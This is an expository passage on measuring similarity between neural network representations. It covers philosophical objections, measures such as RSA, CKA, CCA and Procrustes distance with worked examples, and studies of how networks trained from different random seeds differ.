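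They illustrate the problem with two people's concepts of a rock. The two people agree about the hardness, colour and weight of rocks, but one of them also ranks things by how animate they are and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. They agree on every dimension they share, yet their concepts of a rock seem quite different.

This example is a weaker objection to the distance correlation score than to the view that Fodor and Lepore attribute to Churchland. They describe him as fitting the smaller space inside the larger one and comparing only what the two have in common. Laakso and Cottrell's score includes every dimension of both spaces. If the stimuli include animals, rocks will be closer to the animals in the second person's space than in the first person's, and the score will fall. The score will not reflect the difference if the stimuli are all rocks and furniture that both people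 consider equally lifeless.

### Whether matching distances could settle what a network represents

Two networks can have matching distances but represent different properties. Suppose that in a set of pictures everything red is round and everything green is square. One network learns to name the colours and another to name the shapes. Both could form the same two clusters, and comparing their distances could then give a score of 1. Showing them red squares would reveal the difference, but other properties might still vary together in the new pictures.

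The same problem affects the later general form of the method, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini developed in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008) to compare brains and models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings from such comparisons could result from incorrect inferences about mechanism.

Distances may also fail to determine which pattern in one network corresponds to which in the other. If five clusters are equally far apart, all 120 ways of pairing them with five equally spaced clusters in a second network fit the distances perfectly. Churchland expected that the solids could generally be matched in only one way. This is plausible if the distances are all different, but giving each category its own output unit provides no reason for any two clusters to be closer than the rest. Calvo Garzon (1999) argues in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability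 Thesis* that the connectionist notion of similarity allows more than one translation between networks.

Laakso and Cottrell's stimulus labels avoid this ambiguity by fixing the pairing in advance. But if the labels determine which cluster means "red", the cluster's meaning depends partly on what causes it, not only on its distances to other clusters. Fodor and Lepore raise this problem with Churchland, asking why, if causal links to the world can fix the meaning of a dimension, similar links can't fix the meaning of "dog" without any appeal to its position in the space.

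A further difficulty is that two people will know different names, faces and stories about their grandmothers, and these facts may affect the activation patterns for "grandmother". In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón (2003) argues that Churchland's supporters can't use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to solve this problem. The design of the experiments supports him. The colour networks differed in input encoding, width and starting weights, but they all learned the same labels for the same samples, so none had learned facts about colours that the others lacked.

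According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection implies that the measured similarity between two people's concepts of a grandmother would be very low. The distance correlation score might not show this, because it is calculated over the whole set of stimuli. With 100 stimuli, any one of them appears in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%. Two networks could place "grandmother" quite differently and still get a high score, as long as the other distances matched. Correlating only the 99 distances that involve "grandmother" would be more informative, but it wouldn't settle how much two representations can differ and still count as the same concept.

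Nicholas Shea offers a different account of which features of the space carry content. His theory of content for feedforward networks (Shea 2003) builds on Churchland's work. According to Townsend's summary of a later version from 2007, clusters of activation patterns carry content, and each cluster represents the category with which it is most strongly associated. Exact distances between clusters matter much less on this view.

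Townsend's small face networks recognised the same people but differed in which people had similar average patterns. On Shea's account, the networks could all represent the same ten individuals. On Churchland's, they would represent those individuals differently, because the relations among the average patterns are part of what the patterns mean. The overall score of 0.83 would wrongly suggest that the two accounts agree about these networks.

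A third account, which Townsend attributes to Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, requires the relations among activation patterns to resemble relations among the things they represent. Agreement between two networks is not enough, since they could share an arrangement that does not match the world. Townsend's results support this account for colours, where the hidden layers matched human judgements. His face networks provide less support, because their arrangements varied and did not always follow intuitive ideas of facial similarity.

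To test whether the distances between clusters affect what a network does, a researcher could gradually move an activation vector from one person's cluster towards another's and record which names the network outputs along the way. If two networks arrange the same people differently, the path may pass through a third person's region in one network but not in the other. The networks would then output different names for intermediate patterns, even though both name every photograph in the collection correctly.

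## Similarity measures that followed: RSA, canonical correlation, CKA and Procrustes distance

Laakso and Cottrell correlated the Euclidean distances between representations in one network with those in another. A researcher can instead use a different distance, compare the two lists of distances in another way, or not use distances at all. The Transmitter cites a review that documented well over 30 methods for comparing neural systems, and adds that many of them are based on a few ideas.

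The measures below all start from two tables of activations, X for one network and Y for the other. Both tables have one row per stimulus, in the same order, and one column per unit. Centring a table means subtracting each column's mean from the entries in that column. The size of a table, written ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (its Frobenius norm).

This example reuses the two-unit network and adds a fourth stimulus, D, with input (0, 0). Y comes from the same network with unit 1's incoming weights doubled and its outgoing weight halved, which leaves every output unchanged.

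| Stimulus | X | Y | X centred | Y centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (1.5, −2) | (3, −2) |
| B | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1.5, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| C | (3, 4) | (6, 4) | (1.5, 2) | (3, 2) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.5, −2) | (−3, −2) |

### RSA: comparing the order of the distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, follows the same steps as Laakso and Cottrell's method, but it usually replaces each distance with its rank before correlating the lists, which gives Spearman's correlation:

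RSA(X, Y) = correlation between the ranks of X's distances and the ranks of Y's distances.

RSA treats two networks as similar when they rank the pairs of stimuli in the same order by distance, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Squaring every distance in one network would change the distance correlation score but not the RSA score.

Using ranks reduces the problem Townsend found in his face networks, where a shared division into people could produce a high score by itself, because ranks discard the size of the gap between short and long distances. If all the within-category distances are shorter than all the others in both networks, the shared categories alone give an expected rank correlation of about 3p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of pairs within a category. For the CAFE photographs this is only 0.24, compared with about 0.80 in the earlier calculation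 for the distance correlation score. With two large categories of equal size it would be 0.75, so a high score can still reflect little more than shared categories.

Using ranks also helps in the example of small and large animals and vehicles, where the trees matched although the networks related the two categories in opposite ways. The distance correlation was 0.91, but the rank correlation was 0.52. Ranks don't capture wide gaps between groups, which is also a drawback of Baker's gamma.

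RSA is invariant to rotation when it uses Euclidean distances, but not when it uses correlation distances, which are common in neuroscience. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists RSA as not invariant by default, while *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes it as invariant. Both can be right, depending on the distance used.

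Later work on RSA has improved the distances themselves. A cross-validated distance removes the upward bias that noise gives to squared distances between class averages. The researcher splits each class's examples into two halves and computes the difference between the two class averages in each half, giving two vectors, (a₁ − b₁) and (a₂ − b₂). The estimate is their inner product:

d² = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂).

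The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. When two classes have the same true average, the estimates scatter evenly around zero, so some are negative. Negative estimates cause no problem for a correlation, but they could give a dendrogram negative merge heights, which would be hard to interpret.

The current methods also estimate how much a score would vary with new stimuli. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* does this by redrawing the stimuli with replacement and leaving out the distances between copies of the same stimulus. Generalising to new subjects as well requires a correction, because redrawing stimuli and subjects together counts the variance from measurement noise three times. If redrawing only the stimuli gives a variance V₁, redrawing only the subjects gives V₂, and redrawing both gives V₁₂, then 2V₁ + 2V₂ − V₁₂ counts the noise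 once. In a comparison of artificial networks, each separately trained network would take the place of a subject.

Unlike a dendrogram, RSA uses the distance for every pair, but its single number doesn't show which stimuli group together.

### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does not compare distances. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in one network and a weighted sum of the units in the other whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. If that layer has p units, the score is the average of the p correlations:

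CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ)/p.

Because the weights can take any values, the score is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. It ignores shifts, rotations and the stretching of individual directions. Such differences arguably should not count, because the next layer can cancel them. If an invertible matrix A changes a layer's activations from X to XA, multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of A restores the original output.

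This makes CCA nearly the opposite of a dendrogram, which can change completely when a layer is stretched.

The score also becomes useless when the units outnumber the stimuli. After centring, a unit's activations for n stimuli are n numbers that sum to zero, and all such lists form a space of n − 1 dimensions. If the second network's layer has n − 1 units whose centred activations are linearly independent, weighted sums of those units can produce every list in that space. They can therefore match any weighted sum of the first network's units exactly, so every canonical correlation is 1.

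Sejnowski and Rosenberg's NETtalk trees had 79 leaves, and each hidden layer had 80 units. With more units than leaves, CCA would generally give a perfect score to any two of those networks, or to a trained network and a table of random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure invariant to invertible linear transformations has this problem, and point out that some layers of image networks have more units than there are training images.

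Adding stimuli reduces the problem only slowly. With 80 units in each layer and 161 stimuli, two unrelated layers would still have an average squared canonical correlation of about 0.5.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a variant of CCA that first discards small variations as noise. It finds the directions in which each layer's activations vary most, keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, and applies CCA to what remains. Raghu and colleagues describe the method as invariant to affine transformations (invertible linear transformations combined with shifts). Kornblith and colleagues note that this is true only if the transformation doesn't change which directions survive the first step. Shrinking a direction enough can remove it from the comparison.

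SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, regardless of how much variance each explains. Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead weights each correlation by how much its direction contributes to the original activations. The weights come from only one of the two networks, so swapping the networks can change the score.

Kornblith and colleagues also reject the argument for ignoring stretches. The next layer can undo a stretch, but the stretch still affects training. In linear networks, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the input varies most, so stretching a layer would change the course of learning.

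### Linear CKA: comparing inner products

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) restores the importance of scale. For centred tables, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Centre both tables.
2. Multiply every column of Y by every column of X, add up each product over the stimuli, and add the squares of the results.
3. Divide by the same kind of quantity for each network compared with itself, as in the formula.

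In the example, YᵀX has 18 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀX has 9 and 16 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 36 and 16. CKA is therefore (18² + 16²)/(√(9² + 16²) × √(36² + 16²)) = 580/723.2, or 0.80.

The formula compares units with units, but comparing stimuli with stimuli gives the same result. The table XXᵀ contains the inner product between every two stimuli in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Multiplying the matching entries of these tables and adding the products gives ‖YᵀX‖². CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written as one long list. It ranges from 0 to 1, and shifts, rotations and changes in a layer's overall scale leave it unchanged.

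Inner products contain the same information as distances. If K is the centred table of inner products, the squared distance between stimuli i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Conversely, subtracting the row and column averages from a table of squared distances, adding back the overall average and multiplying by −½ gives K. This supports The Transmitter's description of RSA and CKA as formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. The equivalence doesn't extend to the usual form of RSA, which uses ranks.

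A researcher can build a Euclidean dendrogram from the tables that CKA compares. If CKA is exactly 1, the two networks' distances are proportional and their trees have the same shape. A value slightly below 1 is a much weaker guarantee that the trees match, because CKA gives most of its weight to the directions with the largest variance.

Suppose two networks each have one direction with variance 100 and nine with variance 1, and only the large direction is shared. The large direction contributes 100² = 10,000 to both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, while the nine small ones add 9 to the denominator alone, so CKA is 10,000/10,009, or 0.999. The average canonical correlation is only 0.1, because one direction in ten matches. If the large direction separates animals from vehicles, the two networks' dendrograms could share their top division and nothing below it.

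Brain measurements show a milder version of this. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), CKA and RSA values for cortical regions correlated at 0.91. But CKA was relatively high for a region involved in recognising objects and relatively low for early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

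A large number of units can also inflate CKA, although less than it inflates CCA. With 79 stimuli and two 80-unit layers of independent random numbers, the standard formula gives a CKA of about 0.5. Adjusted estimators remove this bias.

### Procrustes distance: rotating one network onto the other

Procrustes distance takes the geometric idea literally. It moves one arrangement of points onto the other as closely as possible by rotation and reflection, then measures the remaining misfit. *Geometric Stability* (2026) sets out the steps:

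1. Centre X and Y and divide each by its size, so that both have size 1.
2. Compute YᵀX and factor it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is a diagonal table of non-negative numbers, the singular values.
3. Rotate Y by UVᵀ, which is the best possible rotation.
4. Measure the difference between X and the rotated Y.

The researcher can get the distance without carrying out the rotation:

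d(X, Y) = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s),

where s is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. This version of the formula also works when the layers differ in width.

In the example, the singular values are 18 and 16, so s is 34. The squared sizes of the centred tables are 25 and 52, so the distance before scaling is √(25 + 52 − 68) = 3. No rotation improves the fit here, so the whole misfit comes from unit 1, where each of the four stimuli is 1.5 away from its counterpart. The four squared misfits of 2.25 add up to 9, the square of the distance. After scaling both tables to size 1, the distance is 0.34, where 0 is a perfect match and √2, about 1.41, is the maximum.

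Procrustes distance gives a separate misfit for each stimulus, which a dendrogram and the other scores do not. If two networks represent everything except lorries similarly, the lorries will usually have larger misfits than the other stimuli after the rotation.

Procrustes distance is also a proper metric, meaning that the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The distance 1 − CKA doesn't have this property. For example, suppose network 1 varies along one direction, network 2 along an unrelated direction and network 3 equally along both. CKA is 0.71 between network 3 and each of the others but 0 between networks 1 and 2. The distances are therefore 0.29, 0.29 and 1, and the distance between networks 1 and 2 is greater than the sum of the other two, 0.58. The angle whose cosine is CKA does satisfy the rule. With a metric, one can place many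 networks in a common space or build a dendrogram whose leaves are networks.

Shifting a layer changes the distance unless the tables are centred first, and enlarging a layer changes it unless they are scaled. When two layers differ in width, Wu and colleagues add columns of zeros to the narrower one, which gives the same answer as the formula above.

Procrustes distance weights directions more evenly than CKA does. If two representations share one direction of variance 100 and each has nine unrelated directions of variance 1, CKA is 0.999 but the scaled Procrustes distance is 0.41. With a hundred small directions instead of nine, CKA is still 0.99 but the Procrustes distance rises to 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high enough CKA guarantees a low Procrustes error after the best rescaling. The example shows that this guarantee must weaken as the number of small directions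 grows.

### One change to a layer, six answers

The doubled unit produces the following scores. The cophenetic correlation uses complete linkage, and the other distance-based scores use Euclidean distance.

| Measure | X compared with Y | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Cophenetic correlation between trees | −0.50 | 1 |
| Distance correlation score | 0.37 | 1 |
| RSA with ranks | 0.50 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 1 |
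| Average canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, tables scaled to size 1 | 0.34 | 0 |

The closest pairs in the tree change from A with D and B with C in X to A with C and B with D in Y. CCA finds no difference between X and Y, because doubling a unit is an invertible linear transformation.

All of these values are valid. The two networks compute the same function, which supports the CCA value, but they place different stimuli close together, which supports the value from the tree. The choice between them depends on whether the researcher counts the scale of a unit as part of the representation.

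RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA, and Procrustes distance after centring and scaling are all invariant to shifts, rotations and changes of overall scale, and none is invariant to stretching along one direction. They still give very different estimates of how much two representations differ, so a list of invariances is not enough to choose between them.

### The layer-pairing test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed that if two networks differ only in their starting weights, a good similarity measure should find each layer in one most similar to the corresponding layer in the other. To test measures this way, they trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on small photographs in ten classes, left out the output layers, and counted how often each measure identified the correct layer.

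| Measure | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

Guessing would succeed about one time in ten, so most versions of CCA did no better than chance, and one systematically picked the wrong layers. The numerator of CKA alone was 22.2% accurate, and dividing it by the sizes of the two tables raised this to 99.3%. The normalisation therefore matters as much as comparing inner products, because without it, layers with large activations tend to look similar to every other layer.

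CKA with a Gaussian kernel scored between 80.6% and 99.3%, depending on the kernel's width.

The result was strong evidence for CKA in 2019, but it doesn't generalise to every network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the design behind most language models, using networks whose layers all had the same width. All the measures did better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best.

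The test is also easy to pass, because layers at different depths can differ a great deal. A measure can tell them apart and still miss subtler differences between two networks at the same depth. The test does not check whether a low score means that the networks behave differently. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) judged measures by how well they tracked differences in behaviour, and found that the much older Procrustes distance performed consistently well.

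### No measure wins every test

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far. It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network designs and seven data sets that cover images, language and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). In two of the tests, the networks differ only in their seed, and a good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three other tests use groups of networks that differ in their share of random training labels, their reliance on an artificial clue to the answer, or their amount of altered training data. A good measure should give higher similarity to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as the distance between layers of one network grows.

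The table gives the results for an 18-layer ResNet, an image network. The rows for accuracy, predictions and layer order show correlations with the expected pattern. The other rows show how well each measure separates the groups, with 1 for perfect separation. Jaccard similarity, in the last column, takes each stimulus's nearest neighbours in the two networks and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either.

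| Test | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Predictions | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Artificial clue | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered data | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
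| Layer order | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The ranking of the measures depends on the kind of network, though CKA looks like the best all-round choice here. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for images, and measures based on neighbours also did well for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. For a BERT language model trained on film reviews, none of the measures in the table separated the groups in the artificial-clue test well, with Jaccard similarity scoring 0.64 and CKA 0.38.

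The first two rows matter most for networks that differ only in their seed. The highest correlation in them is only 0.36, so a higher similarity score is weak evidence that a pair of networks will make more similar predictions. However, all the ReSi networks in these tests were trained for the same task in the same way, and small differences are harder to detect than large ones.

Preparing the data can matter as much as choosing the measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they scale the tables to size 1. In the random-label test on BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. The overall size of the activations apparently carried information about the training labels, and scaling removed that information.

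RSA does best when measures are judged by how well they separate families of networks. Wu and colleagues tested this on 35 image networks from six families, grouped by design and by whether training used labels. They scored each measure by how far similarities within families exceeded those between families, relative to the spread of both. RSA scored 3.95, followed by soft matching (a flexible way of pairing units) at 3.59, Procrustes alignment at 3.03 and linear regression at 2.02. They did not include CKA. They acknowledge that the comparison assumes that members of a family should resemble each other. If two families actually have similar representations, a measure that separates them sharply is misleading.

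In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) avoid this assumption by using an external standard. They compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which they calculated from two resonances of the vocal tract without using any of the networks. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the representations almost identically, and the correlations between their rankings were 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as untrained networks. Among 16 trained networks and simple acoustic representations, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

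The choice of vowels could matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much better pretrained speech networks matched the vowels than simple acoustic representations did. For English, the difference in RSA was 0.0545, but two researchers who each picked five English vowel categories at random would get differences 0.146 apart on average. The number of categories had no measurable effect.

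Their title is only partly right about rankings, though. When they limited the comparison to English and to the same 16 representations, the rankings from RSA and Procrustes distance correlated at 0.64. Rankings from two random sets of 14 vowel categories correlated at 0.84, so the choice of measure mattered more than the choice of categories. With sets of five categories, the correlation was only 0.31. These results come from one language and one kind of stimulus, but they suggest caution when comparing networks using only a few classes.

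### Choosing a measure

The Transmitter recommends reporting several measures, since each captures a different aspect of the comparison. This helps only if the measures miss different things. For two networks that differ in their seed, RSA with ranks, linear CKA and Jaccard similarity make a reasonable set. RSA with ranks responds to the order of the distances, linear CKA to the largest directions of variation, and Jaccard similarity to the nearest neighbours. A dendrogram can then show which stimuli account for a disagreement.

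| Question | Suitable measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Which stimuli group together, and at what level? | Dendrogram with stability checks | How members of one group relate to members of another |
| Do the networks put pairs of stimuli in the same order of similarity? | RSA with ranks and Euclidean distances | Width of the gaps between groups |
| Do the largest directions of variation agree? | Linear CKA, adjusted for bias | Differences along small directions |
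| How closely can one arrangement fit the other, and which stimuli don't fit? | Procrustes distance | Overall size, if the tables are scaled |
| Do the layers contain the same information, whatever its scale? | CCA or SVCCA, with far more stimuli than units | Which stimuli are close together |
| Can one network's activations predict the other's? | Linear regression, tested on new stimuli | Whether prediction also works in the other direction |
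| Does each stimulus have the same nearest neighbours? | Jaccard similarity | Arrangement of distant stimuli |

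## How alike are networks that differ only in their seed?

Networks that differ only in their seed usually arrange broad categories of stimuli in similar ways. Their arrangements of individual stimuli are less alike, and most single units in one network have no close counterpart in another. Researchers have found this in both image and language networks, although the size of the differences depends heavily on the measure.

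### Matching the units of two image networks

Li and colleagues also compared their four image networks, which had almost the same accuracy, unit by unit. The networks were based on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. (A convolutional unit responds to the same pattern at every position in the image.) The researchers recorded every unit's activations on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then correlated each unit in one network with each unit in the same layer of another.

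| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

First-layer units mostly respond to edges and patches of colour. Many, such as detectors for diagonal edges, recurred across networks, but others had no counterpart with a correlation much above 0.3. When Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, only one of the eight best first-layer pairs changed.

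Forcing each unit in one network to pair with a different unit in the other often produced poor matches. Li and colleagues suggest that the two networks may devote different numbers of units to the same patterns. If one has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six must pair with an almost unrelated unit.

To allow for this, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting a unit fairly well took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Many units without a partner were therefore mixtures of a few units in the other network, like the rotated units in the two-unit example.

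Predictions for layers 3 to 5 were poor. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting had failed. Failed fitting probably explains at least part of the error, because adding a mild penalty reduced the error in layer 4 from 0.478 to 0.423, and the mapping without the penalty could have used the same weights.

### A tree of units instead of a tree of stimuli

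Li and colleagues then clustered the 192 first-layer units of two networks, 96 from each, in a single tree. They used the prediction weights as similarities and merged groups by average linkage. The leaves of this tree were units from both networks, whereas each NETtalk network had its own tree with stimuli as leaves.

A tree of units can show which features two networks share and how many units each network has for them, but it can't show which stimuli a network represents similarly. In the two-unit example, doubling a unit changed the tree of stimuli, but a tree based on correlations between units would still pair the doubled unit with the original. Rotating the layer didn't change the tree of stimuli, but no units matched afterward.

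Most of the smallest groups in Li and colleagues' tree contained one unit from each network. This is weak evidence that the networks share features, because the method almost guarantees such pairs. They set the similarity between any two units of the same network to zero, so the strongest link always joined units from different networks. The units in a group also responded to similar patterns, which is better evidence. They illustrate this with two groups, each containing four units from each network.

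They also tried spectral clustering, another way of dividing items into groups, using correlations both within and between networks. Some groups contained units from only one network, while others mixed unequal numbers from both. For example, in the second layer, four units in one network and three in the other responded to green objects.

Shared features can differ in scale. A second-layer unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. If variation across images grows in proportion to average activation, this feature contributes about 20 times as much to squared Euclidean distances in the first network. Two networks with matching units can therefore produce different dendrograms of the same stimuli.

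### Distances between images

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues compared distance matrices instead of units. They trained ten copies of each of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Copies of the same network differed only in their starting weights, and the order of the training images was the same. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9% for the nine-layer network and from 77.6% to 79.0% for the seven-layer one.

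They measured the distances among 1,000 test images, 100 per category, and compared all 45 pairs of copies. Their score, representational consistency, is the square of the distance correlation score. When they used correlation distance, consistency was high in the first layer but fell to 0.44 in the deepest layer of the nine-layer network and 0.71 in that of the other network. The unsquared correlations were about 0.67 and 0.84.

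Mehrer and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different photographs of the same ten categories. Consistency fell about as much as it did when only the starting weights differed.

The pattern differed slightly in ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where consistency was lowest (0.62) in the first fully connected layer and was 0.84 in the last layer before the output. Networks can therefore disagree most before their final layers, as they did in Li and colleagues' unit matching.

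The table gives the consistency in the final layer of the nine-layer network.

| Distances compared | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Among individual images | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Among category averages | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The copies largely agreed about which categories were similar, but much less about individual images. Averaging alone does not explain this difference, because consistency was significantly lower when Mehrer and colleagues averaged random groups of images instead of categories, with 95% of values between 0.14 and 0.81. Consistency among images of the same category fell with depth about as much as consistency among all images. They conclude that the copies differ mainly in how they arrange images within each category. Only 10% of the pairs are within a category, but such differences can still lower the whole score because moving an image inside its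 cluster also changes its distance to every other cluster.

This layer has ten channels, one for each category, so some agreement about the categories is expected. Even so, the result contrasts with Townsend's small face networks, which showed almost no agreement about which people were similar. This may be because cats look more like dogs than like lorries, whereas the differences among ten faces may be too slight to produce the same arrangement in every network.

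Consistency also fell with depth when Mehrer and colleagues used cosine or Euclidean distance, or compared only the lengths of the activation vectors, though the size of the drop varied. Euclidean distance gave the highest consistency, partly because it includes differences in overall activation, which may hide subtler disagreements.

Layers that separated the categories more clearly were less consistent, with a correlation of −0.92. Since separation increased with depth while consistency decreased, the correlation does not show that one caused the other. An experiment by Mehrer and colleagues suggests that it did not. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. Switching off 60% of the units made the clusters tighter but raised the final layer's consistency from 0.44 to 0.65.

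Training made Mehrer and colleagues' copies less alike. Consistency in the final layer was high after one pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose. In Laakso and Cottrell's experiment, by contrast, training brought networks with different input encodings closer together. Mehrer and colleagues' copies all received the same pixels, so they may have started with similar distances between their representations of the inputs and had more room to diverge.

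### Conclusions from a single network

Neuroscientists often compare a single trained network with brain recordings. Mehrer and colleagues warn that a good or bad match may partly reflect that network's random starting weights. They recommend treating networks like experimental participants and basing conclusions on a group of them.

This is not always possible. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares a visual area of the monkey brain with networks trained on different tasks, but has only one network for each task. The paper defends this by noting that the best-matching AlexNet layer was the third, where Mehrer and colleagues had found a consistency above 0.95. This argument is reasonable for AlexNet but weaker for the paper's other networks, because consistency varied considerably between designs.

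Newer studies use groups of networks from the start. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trains ten copies of a language model on each of three objectives. It estimates uncertainty by leaving out one copy at a time, because pairs that share a network are not independent. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests whether speech models keep traces of their first language after being switched to another. It uses the agreement between separately initialised models trained on the same language as the maximum expected agreement.

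### A small shared core

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, trained 20 copies of an 18-layer ResNet from different random weights and looked for directions in activation space that recur across them. They divided each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. This gave 36,596 directions. For each one, they tested how well a weighted sum of another copy's activations could predict an image's position along it, and took the median correlation over the other 19 copies.

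Most directions scored near 0, but a small number, found at every depth, scored close to 1. These results are compatible with the high agreement that other measures find, because Chen and Bonner count every direction equally, while CKA can be close to 1 when only the few directions with the most variance match.

Chen and Bonner may also have underestimated how many directions recur. They fitted and tested the predictions on only 872 images, and with so few images, directions with little variance are hard to predict even if both networks have them.

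Untrained copies also had some directions in common, so a direction that recurs across copies was not necessarily learned. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar result with a different score. Untrained networks averaged 0.223 when compared with one another, against 0.030 for random noise.

Chen and Bonner found the same pattern among 19 networks with different architectures and among nine trained on different tasks. The results from different seeds count against a strong version of some researchers' proposal that all sufficiently capable models converge on a single representation. If networks that differ only in their seed do not share most of their directions, there is little reason to expect networks of different designs to do so.

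### Neurons and attention heads in language models

Single units recur even less often in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each other copy, then subtracted the highest correlation after randomly mixing that other copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

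Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Neurons that recurred usually had a clear function, such as responding to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. These percentages are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who did not subtract a baseline.

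Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is clearly the right one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice matters. Three-quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons in the small GPT-2 passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. The share above 0.5 had risen from 4.7% since the first quarter of training. By this measure the copies became slightly more alike as they learned, whereas Mehrer and colleagues' image networks became less alike.

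Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. If those others made up about 94% of the neurons, the result is surprising and needs replication.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 small model designs and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small. A head's attention scores form a table with tokens as rows and columns, so one can compare heads from different networks directly, as with distance matrices. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy.

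In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were also the least stable in the other deep designs. Part of this dip may come from the matching method. Bali and colleagues found that heads within early and late layers resemble one another more, which makes each head more likely to have a good match in another copy.

Stability also depended on the training method. Adding a form of weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable with almost no effect on performance. Two groups of networks can therefore perform about equally well but differ in how consistent their heads are across seeds.

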